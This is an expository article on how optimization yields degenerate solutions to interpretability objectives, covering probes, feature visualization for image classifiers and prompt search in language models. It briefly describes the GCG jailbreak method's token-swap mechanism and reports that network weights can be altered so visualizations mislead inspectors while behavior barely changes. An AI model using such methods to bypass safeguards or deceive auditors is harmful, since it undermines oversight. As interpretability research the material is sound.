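# How optimization finds degenerate solutions to interpretability objectives

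## Interpretability objectives and what counts as a degenerate solution

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Training sets the numbers in that chain by automatically and repeatedly adjusting them on examples, so there is no program text where a person could look up what a given part does. Researchers have to run experiments to find out, for instance, which images make one part of an image classifier respond, or whether a language model has some internal record that a statement is true.

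In many interpretability experiments, the researcher turns a question into a number and has a computer search for something, such as an image, a set of weights or a vector, that makes the number as high as possible. Such searches are very good at raising the number, but the candidate with the highest number may have little to do with what the researcher wanted to know.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

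A network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a language model, each layer computes one list for every word or word fragment. A neuron, in the simplest usage, is one entry in the list. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Researchers multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add up the products. They read the result, called the dot product, as the strength of some property.

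A neuron is then the direction with a one in a single place and zeros elsewhere. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treat both neurons and combinations of neurons as directions, and report that random directions often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that linear directions in language models can influence many high-level properties of behavior, including sentiment, truthfulness and the refusal of requests.

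A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector. A researcher fits these weights on labeled examples so that their dot product with the activations is high when the property is present. The weights therefore form a direction in activation space. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes how researchers have used such directions to measure traits such as sycophancy.

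In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations while the network runs and observes how the output changes. The simplest steering vector is the mean activation on one set of examples minus the mean on a contrasting set. Other methods find the vector by optimization, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys them.

The usual optimization method is gradient ascent. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each adjustable number increases. Gradient ascent takes a small step along the gradient, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

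### Three choices and a definition

An interpretability objective is a score that someone optimizes to learn about a network. A complete statement of one specifies the score, the set of allowed solutions, and the optimizer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical case, in which the goal is to change a starting image, which may be a photograph or random noise, so that one chosen entry of the network's activation becomes as large as possible. The score is that entry, any change is allowed, and the optimizer is a gradient method that begins at the starting image. On ordinary networks, such searches tend to produce images that look meaningless to people.

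A degenerate solution scores well on the objective but lacks the property the researcher meant the score to measure. Whether a solution is degenerate therefore depends on the researcher's purpose. An image full of noise may correctly show which input drives a neuron highest, but it is degenerate if the researcher wants to know what the neuron responds to in photographs. A search can work correctly and still find a degenerate solution, and a stronger optimizer may well make the problem worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

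### A worked example with two axes

Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, x₁ and x₂. On natural inputs, the two are independent and have mean zero, with standard deviations of 10 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. A linear probe with weights w = (1, 5) gives the score s(x) = x₁ + 5x₂.

The second weight is five times the first, but it barely affects the probe's score on natural data. The variance of the score is 1² × 10² + 5² × 0.1² = 100 + 0.25, so the second axis contributes about 0.25% of it.

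A large weight on such a quiet axis can arise in ordinary ways, and it is sometimes useful. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels, of which only the first differs between two classes. The best linear classifier still puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second can cancel noise in the first. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

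In other cases the weight is left over from before training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies small networks whose training data do not vary in some directions. Training never changes the first-layer weights in those directions, so they keep their random starting values. Smaller starting values reduce the problem, and so does adding a regularizer, here a term in the training objective that penalizes large weights.

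Now suppose a researcher wants to know what the probe detects, and searches for the activation that maximizes its score.

Without a constraint, the objective has no maximum, because the point t·w = (t, 5t) scores t + 25t = 26t, which grows without bound as t increases.

An obvious repair is to limit the length of x, written ‖x‖, to some radius r. The dot product of w and x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the best x points along w and has the full length allowed: x = r·w/‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ = √(1² + 5²) = √26, or about 5.10. With r = 10, the optimum is (1.96, 9.81) and the score is 10 × 5.10 = 51. This radius is reasonable, since natural activations in this example have a root-mean-square length of almost exactly 10. Even so, the optimum's second coordinate is 9.81/0.1 = 98 standard deviations from its mean, a value no natural input would produce.

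A more modest objective is to find the smallest change from the mean that reaches a score of 10, a common value on natural data. Any change can be split into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The second part adds length without affecting the score, so the shortest change lies entirely along w. For a target score c, it is δ = c·w/‖w‖². *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2015) uses the same calculation to find the smallest change to an input that flips a linear classifier, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the same formula. With c = 10, the change is 10 × (1, 5)/26 = (0.38, 1.92). Its length is 1.96, a fifth of that of a typical activation, but it still lies 19 standard deviations out on the second axis, so a low norm doesn't guarantee resemblance to the data.

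Measuring distance in units of the data's own spread works better here. For independent axes, the Mahalanobis distance of a point from the mean is √((x₁/10)² + (x₂/0.1)²). Write z₁ = x₁/10 and z₂ = x₂/0.1. In these rescaled coordinates the score becomes 10z₁ + 0.5z₂, so the effective weights are (10, 0.5) and the first axis dominates. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to 1 means limiting the length of z to 1, so the argument about angles applies again and gives z = (10, 0.5)/√100.25 = (0.999, 0.050). Converting back gives x = (9.99, 0.005), with a score of √100.25, or about 10. This point is about one standard deviation from the mean on the first axis and 0.05 on the second, so it looks like data.

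For correlated axes, the general solution is x = k·Σw/√(wᵀΣw), where k is the distance allowed and Σ is the covariance matrix of the entries. Haufe and colleagues derive the same direction, Σw, as the pattern for a linear classifier, since it gives the covariance of each channel with the classifier's output. In their two-channel example, the weights (1, 2) give the pattern (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the uninformative channel. The weights w show which change moves the reading fastest, but a researcher who asks what a probe detects usually wants to know what the data tend to look like when the reading is high, which Σw shows.

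Real activations are at least as lopsided as this example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in its data, which consisted of 8,192-entry activations from the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Having many quiet axes also makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose the probe had a hundred quiet axes with weight 0.5 each instead of one with weight 5. The length of w would still be √26, but the smallest change that scores 10 would now move each quiet coordinate by only 0.19, or 1.9 standard deviations. Checking each coordinate separately against a threshold of three standard deviations would not flag the change. Its Mahalanobis distance would still be 19, compared with about 10 for an ordinary point in that many dimensions.

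The Mahalanobis limit also has a weakness, because it describes the data as an ellipsoid around a mean. If x₁ were close to +10 for half the data and close to −10 for the other half, its mean would be about zero, and the point at the mean would have distance zero even though no data lay near it. Not all concepts follow straight lines, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites steering work that moves activations along a curved surface, based on evidence that some concepts fit such a shape better.

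### Three failures that recur

The example contains three separate failures. They often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

In the first, the solution leaves the data distribution. The points (1.96, 9.81) and (0.38, 1.92) are off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations that occur when the network runs on natural data. The probe does read high there, but natural data barely constrain the weight that produces the reading. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives a formula for the share of normally distributed points that change class when a linear classifier tilts toward a low-variance axis. For the two-axis data, turning the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 5), a rotation of 79 degrees, reclassifies only 1.6 percent of points. If the axis has no variance, the share is zero. *Built-in Vulnerabilities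 to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates this on images of handwritten threes and sevens, whose outermost pixels are never active and therefore give directions with no variance. Adding any multiple of such a direction to a classifier's weights leaves its performance on natural images unchanged, but larger multiples make it easier to fool with small changes along that direction.

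The second failure is exploiting scale. In the unconstrained search, the score rises because t rises, and nothing else about the solution changes. A limit on length stops the growth, but the best score is always 5.10 times the radius, so it depends mostly on which radius the researcher picked. The Mahalanobis limit has the same problem. A distance of 50 would give (499, 0.25), which points in a sensible direction but is far too large.

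Scale can also mislead without any unusual activations. Doubling the probe's weights to (2, 10) doubles every score on natural data, so an objective that rewards high scores would improve even though the probe classifies every point exactly as before. Shrinking values can similarly lower a penalty. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and it can reduce a penalty on the size of its coefficients by shrinking them.

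The third failure occurs when many unrelated answers score equally well. Every point on the line x₁ + 5x₂ = 10 scores 10, including (10, 0), (0, 2) and (−40, 10), so the answer found depends on the optimizer. Gradient ascent from the mean in the original coordinates moves along w and reaches a score of 10 at (0.38, 1.92). In the rescaled coordinates, which *Feature Visualization* recommends as a good first guess for this kind of search, it moves along Σw and reaches 10 at (9.98, 0.005). The network and the score are the same in both runs, so a researcher who saw only one result might mistake an effect of the coordinates for a fact about the network.

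Probes have the same ambiguity. The weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92, but their readings on natural data correlate at 0.995. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) therefore weights the comparison by the covariance of the data, which gives the same 0.995 for this pair. Across three language models and 24 datasets, the weighted similarity between a probe and one trained on a new dataset accounted for at least 93 percent of the variation in how well the first probe worked on that dataset. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for as little as 6 percent.

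The effect is easy to see in images. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its activation near the end of the network almost matched that of the second, yet the altered picture still looked like the first. Using only natural activations does not prevent such ties. For example, (10, 0) and (9.5, 0.1) both score 10, and both lie within about one standard deviation of the mean on each axis.

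## Images that maximize a neuron

Feature visualization applies this kind of search to image classifiers. The researcher chooses a neuron and looks for the image x that makes its activation a(x) as large as possible:

x* = arg max a(x)

The usual way to find an image that maximizes a neuron's activation is gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from random noise. This suits images better than text because gradient ascent relies on tiny changes, which are possible for pixels but not words.

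The target can also be a direction, or a class logit, which is the score a classifier computes for a class such as "gorilla" before it converts the scores to probabilities. A class's probability can rise because the evidence for it grows or because the evidence for other classes shrinks, and *Feature Visualization* reports that the second is often easier to achieve. Maximizing logits gave better-looking images than maximizing probabilities, possibly just because probabilities are harder to optimize.

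A researcher could instead search a set of photographs for those that activate the neuron most. But photographs contain many things, and an optimized image can help separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. It can also reveal responses that the top photographs miss. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One channel (a neuron repeated at every position in the image) responded most strongly to dog faces, but also to flowers. The nine photographs with the highest activations contained no flowers, but the optimized images showed traces of them.

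### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Those images came from a search with several constraints. Yosinski and colleagues describe the typical results of an unconstrained search as a collection of "hacks": extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall structure.

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls across the image. Smooth shading consists of low frequencies, while fine grain and checkerboards consist of high ones. In natural images, most of the energy is in the low frequencies.

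Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why the gradient favors high-frequency changes to an image. Some edge filters in the first layer of their network respond to slow changes in brightness, and others to fast ones. On natural images, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. For a second-layer neuron to draw equally on both groups, its weights on the high-frequency filters must be about 17 times as large, just as the quiet axis had the large weight in the two-axis example. The gradient travels back to the pixels through the same weights, so it favors high-frequency changes by a similar factor.

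The network's architecture probably contributes too. Many image networks reduce the resolution of their activations by pooling neighboring values or by moving a filter several pixels at a time, so some pixels influence the output through more paths than others. *Feature Visualization* shows that each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but says nobody fully understands why the high-frequency patterns form.

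Extreme pixel values are a case of exploiting scale. When a network behaves almost linearly around an image, more contrast produces more activation. The scattered motifs appear because the gradient is almost never exactly zero. Even pixels far from the main object can raise the activation a little, so the search fills the background with fragments that increase it.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) searches for images whose activations point along a chosen concept vector, and reports that the plain version of this search still often produces high-frequency artifacts.

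### Penalties, random shifts and learned priors

One remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximize a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's strength. Penalizing squared pixel values discourages extremes. Penalizing total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, discourages fine grain.

Yosinski and colleagues applied their constraints as small corrections after each gradient step. One correction shrinks all pixel values slightly, and another blurs the image. The other two clear the background by setting pixels to zero, one if their values are small and the other if they contribute little to the activation. No single setting was clearly right, so the team tried 300 random combinations and kept four that complemented one another. Some gave smooth images and others gave sparse outlines. A person can learn something about the gorilla class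 by comparing its four pictures, but most of the differences between them come from the settings.

Blurring and penalties that remove noise also weaken real edges, because edges consist of high frequencies too. The picture for a neuron that responds to fine texture may therefore be misleadingly smooth.

Random transformations partly avoid this drawback. Before each step, the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so the search improves the average activation over many such versions. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, while a picture of a dog's ear still activates the neuron. *Feature Visualization* used modest transformations at each of 2,560 steps: shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes in scale of up to 5 percent, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and a second shift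 of up to 8 pixels.

The strongest remedy is a learned prior, a second model trained on real images. This is often a generator network, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts that list instead of the pixels, so it can reach only images that the generator can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it is hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on photographs may well produce a whole dog for a neuron that responds only to fur.

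### Changing the coordinates

*Feature Visualization* is best known for changing the variables that the search adjusts. Instead of the brightness of each pixel, the search adjusts the strength of each of the waves that make up the image, rescaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy in natural images. The method also separates the color channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

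Rescaling the waves changes how much gradient ascent alters each one. Let z be the new variables and let x = Az be the image they produce, where A rescales the waves and adds them up. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, then the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg. A step of size η along it changes the image by ηAAᵀg, compared with ηg in the original coordinates. For a single wave with scaling factor w, this multiplies the step by w². If a slow wave has a scaling factor ten times that of a fast one, its amplitude changes a hundred times as much for the same pixel gradient.

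As long as no scaling factor is zero, A has an inverse, so every image corresponds to exactly one z and the set of possible images stays the same. An image that maximizes the activation in one set of coordinates also does so in the other. High-frequency noise therefore still gets the same high score, but the search takes much longer to reach it.

The new coordinates make a difference because the search stops after a few thousand steps, before it finds the single best image. The activation also has many local maxima, which are images that no small change can improve, and the coordinates can change which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open how much of the benefit comes from stopping early and how much from reaching a different maximum. The activation kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not finished. But the new coordinates also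 seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when no other constraint was active.

A remedy that depends on the route the optimizer takes can fail when the network changes. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They did not see this excess on older networks such as VGG, and found that no number of random transformations fixed it on the newer ones.

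### Fixing the frequency magnitudes

The alternative that Fel and colleagues propose, magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), does remove images from the allowed set. Each wave has a magnitude, which says how strong it is, and a phase, which says where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural images and never changes it. The search adjusts only the phases φ:

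φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))], with r fixed at the natural average

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. The choice of phase is based on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly from an image's phases and much less from its magnitudes.

This constraint prevents the search from adding high-frequency energy, however long it runs. It also prevents the search from raising the activation by increasing overall contrast, because the magnitudes fix the sum of the squared pixel values. But the constraint does not guarantee a natural-looking image, because the same magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy texture that does not look like a photograph.

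Fel and colleagues compared the methods on 500 images per network, each optimized for one ImageNet class. Two of their measures are distances from real photographs of the class, so lower is better. The first compares each image with its nearest real neighbors in the network's intermediate layers. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the whole set of images with a set of photographs. The researchers also ran six other classifiers on the images and counted how often they chose the intended class.

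| Network | Distance to real neighbors, Fourier / MACO | FID, Fourier / MACO | Recognized by other classifiers, Fourier / MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1815 / 1473 | 250 / 231 | 25–61% / 64–96% |
| ViT | 1817 / 1097 | 258 / 242 | 25–62% / 48–84% |
| ResNetV2 | 1837 / 1248 | 318 / 313 | 20–64% / 82–97% |

MACO did better on every measure, though its advantage in FID was small. The team also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without random crops and noise, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the distance to real neighbors also grew from 618 to 707, so the images that scored best on the objective were the least like photographs.

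Later results are less favorable. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimized images for the classes of a ResNet50 and then used the same network to classify them. The network assigned only 29 percent of the MACO images and 21 percent of the Fourier images to the intended class. This can happen because raising one logit does not stop others from rising further. The result is hard to reconcile with the 82 to 97 percent that other classifiers achieved on the earlier ResNet images. The two studies used different versions of the network and different image sizes, so the method may be quite sensitive to such details.

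### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the search. For each training image, the computer looks for the small change δ that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the error on the changed image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

L is the error on an image x whose correct label is y, and ε limits the size of the change. Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in this way and maximized single entries of the activation near the end of the network. This produced recognizable patterns without a penalty, random transformations or special coordinates. For a given entry, the search produced the same kind of pattern whether it began from noise or from a photograph, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the entry most.

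A linear score w·x suggests why. Changing x by a vector of length ε can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖, so training against such changes effectively penalizes ‖w‖. A large weight on a direction in which natural images barely vary increases ‖w‖ but does little for accuracy, so training shrinks it. In the two-axis example, setting the second weight to zero would reduce the largest possible drop in score from 5.10ε to ε and leave the scores on natural data almost unchanged. The gradient of a linear score is w, so gradient ascent on the retrained score would move mostly along directions in which natural data vary.

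Engstrom and colleagues give a broader reason for deep networks, which are not linear. People hardly notice small changes to an image, so a network that must also ignore them has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. The effect extends well beyond the small changes used in training. When the team again altered one photograph to match another's activation, the robust network required changes much larger than ε.

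The main drawback for interpretability is that adversarial training produces a different network, while researchers usually want to understand one that already exists. A clear image from the robust version does not show what the ordinary version computes. Robust networks also tend to be slightly less accurate.

### Do networks process these images like photographs?

Most of these remedies aim to produce images that people can recognize, but a recognizable image might still activate the neuron in a way that photographs never do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using Inception-V1, the type of network shown in *Feature Visualization*, and images made by that article's method.

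They chose neurons in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should produce roughly the same activations in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this layer by layer with a rank correlation, which checks whether two images activate the same neurons most. They then rescaled the scores so that 1 meant the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 meant the similarity between photographs of different classes.

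The optimized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. A visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the search directly optimizes a neuron in the last layer.

Low scores in the earliest layers would be harmless on their own, because an optimized image may have unusual colors or textures and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers matter more, since researchers have described neurons there as responding to parts of objects. The test covers one network, one method and only last-layer neurons. It can show that something is wrong, but an image that passes may still mislead.

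*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the test with images from a search that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. The search subtracts a penalty λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ from its objective, where f gives the activations in an early or middle layer, so that the network processes the image much as it did the original. Ordinary visualizations again failed. The new images passed, and on average they were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other.

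Part of this success is expected, because the penalty directly rewards natural activations. When λ was zero, the images moved back toward ordinary visualizations. An image that passed could also still explain the network incorrectly. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and maximized the logit for "school bus", features of a school bus appeared, although the original photograph strongly suppressed that logit. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing only the regions that contributed to the logit in the original photograph.

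The gap between optimized images and photographs also makes deception possible. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network's weights can alter it so that its visualizations show almost anything, while its behavior on photographs hardly changes. In one case, every visualization in the last layer changed, but accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A regulator inspecting a company's network should therefore not rely on such images alone.

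### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what feature visualization can guarantee, even with a better optimizer or constraint. They ask whether someone could predict a neuron's activation for a new image if feature visualization worked perfectly and gave the exact images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values.

The trivial guess, halfway between the minimum and the maximum, is wrong by at most half the range, and the theorem shows that no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error. For every neuron, there is another function with the same two extreme images and the same two values for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks in general, even if the person knows that the function is piecewise linear or that it never decreases. A second theorem shows that the person cannot even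 reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

For example, take images with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compare the functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The maximum shows that both pixels raise the activation, but not by how much. Among the cases that Geirhos and colleagues studied, reliable prediction was possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. Partial prediction was possible when there was a known and small enough limit on how fast the function could change.

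These worst-case results show that two extreme images cannot guarantee an understanding of a neuron, but trained networks may be much better behaved than the functions in the proof. Researchers also rarely rely on two images alone. *Feature Visualization* describes a search that produces several images at once and rewards them for being different. For one neuron, the single best image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested fur texture instead. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and color. But the reward for variety can also add unrelated details, so the results also need checking against photographs.

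Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses and not to confirm them, and always combining it with natural examples.

### Tests with people

In a more practical test, Fel and colleagues examined whether the images help people predict what a network will do. They analyzed the answers of 174 online participants. Each trial showed two copies of the same photograph, each with a square hiding a different part, and the participant had to choose the copy that would activate a given neuron more. Some participants saw Fourier visualizations of the neuron, some saw MACO images, and a control group saw neither.

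Participants with Fourier images did not do significantly better than those with no images. MACO images with a mask that fades out unimportant regions roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice compared with the control group. The neurons all stood for familiar classes such as "broccoli" and "hot dog", which may be easier to guess than neurons in the middle of a network. The task also needed careful design, because in a pilot study where the square often covered only background, people with no visualizations were already right 83 percent of the time.

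The study did not include natural examples as an alternative to optimized images. Fel and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Judy Borowski and others in which photographs that strongly activated a neuron were more useful to people than optimized images. This finding weakens the case for the method, since finding such photographs requires only a dataset and no optimization.

*Feature Accentuation* compares its images with natural examples on a harder task. Participants chose between two options to predict a neuron's response to images unlike those that usually activate it most. They were right 50.3 percent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 percent with natural examples and 58.4 percent with accentuated images. The paper reports that the advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about five points, twice the gap between the two kinds of explanation.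 Participants with no explanation did best on 17 of the features tested, while those with natural examples did best on 14. The result is encouraging for searches that start from a photograph, but it is weak evidence that the images they produce help people more than natural photographs do.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older methods. *Probing the Probes* relies on the random transformations from 2017. *SALVE* (2025) maximizes the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, and combines penalties on pixel size and total variation with random transformations. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes MACO as probably the latest addition to the field. It adapts feature visualization to construct neutral reference images for testing other explanation methods.

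Newer work matches the activations of real photographs instead of searching for a maximum. In *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues collect photographs that represent a class or strongly activate a neuron, and record how the activations in each channel are distributed. They then optimize an image until its own activations have a similar distribution. This objective discourages images full of repeated motifs, because they would have too many high activations. For neurons inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, which reduces background such as the grass behind an animal.

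The ResNet50 that recognized 29 percent of the MACO images recognized 99.9 percent of the VITAL images. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified 67 percent of the VITAL images, 13 percent of the MACO images and 69 percent of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also described the VITAL images more accurately in their own words. But VITAL starts from photographs that the researcher has already linked to the neuron. The resulting image is to some extent a summary of those photographs, so it is less likely to reveal a response to something they don't show.

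*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) gives a more general argument against relying on the maximum. In high dimensions, the most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical one. If 100 independent coordinates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable point has every coordinate at zero, but almost all random points lie about 10 units away. An image that maximizes activation minus a penalty can be unrepresentative for the same reason, even if the penalty describes natural images well.

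They propose instead to draw many images from a distribution q that stays as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where s is the activation and β controls how strongly the distribution shifts toward high values. When p is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the score is w·x, q is the same distribution moved to the mean βΣw. The samples therefore shift along Σw, the direction that gave natural-looking answers for a linear probe, and keep the full variation of natural data.

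For real images, nobody has a formula for p, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, they also push the picture toward higher activation. They compared this method with MACO on 100 latents from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on the vision model DINOv3, and tuned each method to reach a similar activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

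The diffusion model is a learned prior, so some of the images' clarity may again come from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may favor natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns to which the network responds. The raters saw only generated images and judged how clear they were, so their ratings don't show whether such images predict a latent's activation better than photographs do.

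## Text that maximizes a direction in a language model

A researcher can run the same kind of search on a language model by looking for the prompt t with the highest f(t), the reading of a chosen neuron or direction. The tiny changes that work on pixels are impossible in text, because text consists of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

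### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model first looks up each token in a table, which gives a vector called the token's embedding. Everything after this step is ordinary arithmetic, so a computer can calculate the gradient g of the score with respect to the embedding at any position. If E(a) is the embedding of the current token and E(b) is that of a replacement, the estimated effect of the swap is

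f(new prompt) − f(old prompt) ≈ (E(b) − E(a))·g

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But the estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Search methods therefore use the estimate to shortlist swaps, then run the model to measure their actual effects.

The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and others published in 2023 as a way to make chat models comply with harmful requests. At each position, GCG shortlists the tokens estimated to improve the objective most, often several hundred. It then tries a batch of random single-token swaps from the shortlists, keeps the best prompt, and repeats.

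In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how well gradient estimates predict which token swaps raise the activation of a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A latent is one entry in the SAE's dictionary, together with a number for how strongly it is active. For 50 latents, the researchers drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones raised the activation. Tokens near the top of the list were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When the researchers drew tokens that the language model rated as probable, many of the helpful ones ranked poorly by gradient estimate.

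### Embeddings that match no token

A search can avoid the estimates by adjusting the embeddings directly, the way image methods adjust pixels. Gradient ascent then works normally, but the vectors it finds usually match no token, so they do not form readable text.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) shows how much this freedom matters. Akar took a steering vector that makes the language model Gemma 2 2B answer in German and recorded the activations it produced. He then searched for 20 embeddings that would produce similar activations without the vector when added to the end of the prompt. With these embeddings, the model answered 29 of 30 prompts in German. A GCG-style search over real tokens, aiming at the same activations, got German answers to 16 of 30. But when Akar replaced each optimized embedding with the nearest real token, none of the answers were in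 German.

The nearest tokens can also be misleading. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports a search for continuous prompts that perform a classification task but whose nearest tokens match an unrelated text chosen in advance. The nearest tokens overlapped 94 percent with the chosen text, and accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the best continuous prompt's. This is probably because token embeddings lie far apart, so a vector can move far enough to change the model's behavior and still be closest to the same token. These prompts are strictly off-distribution, since the network never receives such vectors when it processes text.

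### A penalty on improbable text

Restricting the search to real tokens excludes those vectors but not strange sequences of tokens. GCG usually produces a jumble of languages, punctuation and word fragments. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, attribute this to the objective: fluent text is a tiny part of all possible prompts, and nothing in the search favors it. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), therefore maximizes

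L(t) = f(t) − λ·C(t), with C(t) = −(1/n)·Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. C is the cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. The weight λ is the minimum increase in activation needed to offset each extra unit of cross-entropy.

The best λ varies from neuron to neuron, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. It starts with eight random 12-token prompts. In each round, it shortlists 512 tokens per position by their gradients and makes 32 variants of every prompt, each with one token changed. For each λ, it then keeps the variant with the highest L, whichever prompt it came from. A run lasts 300 rounds, and every 30 rounds EPO discards all but one prompt to encourage exploration. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

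The result is a trade-off curve from fluent prompts with modest activations to gibberish with high ones. For a neuron in layer 17 of the language model Pythia-12B, a prompt at the fluent end is "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with an activation of 3.03 and a cross-entropy of 4.5. Near the other end is "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", with an activation of 3.62 and a cross-entropy of 9.0. The first prompt scores higher on the objective whenever λ is above about 0.13. For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treat values below 6 as reasonably natural.

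EPO can reveal behavior that a dataset would be unlikely to show. One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and EPO found that misspellings and unusual combinations such as "ie example, if" also activated it strongly. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. But at activations below 5, it also responded to many unrelated prompts, which a search for the maximum would miss.

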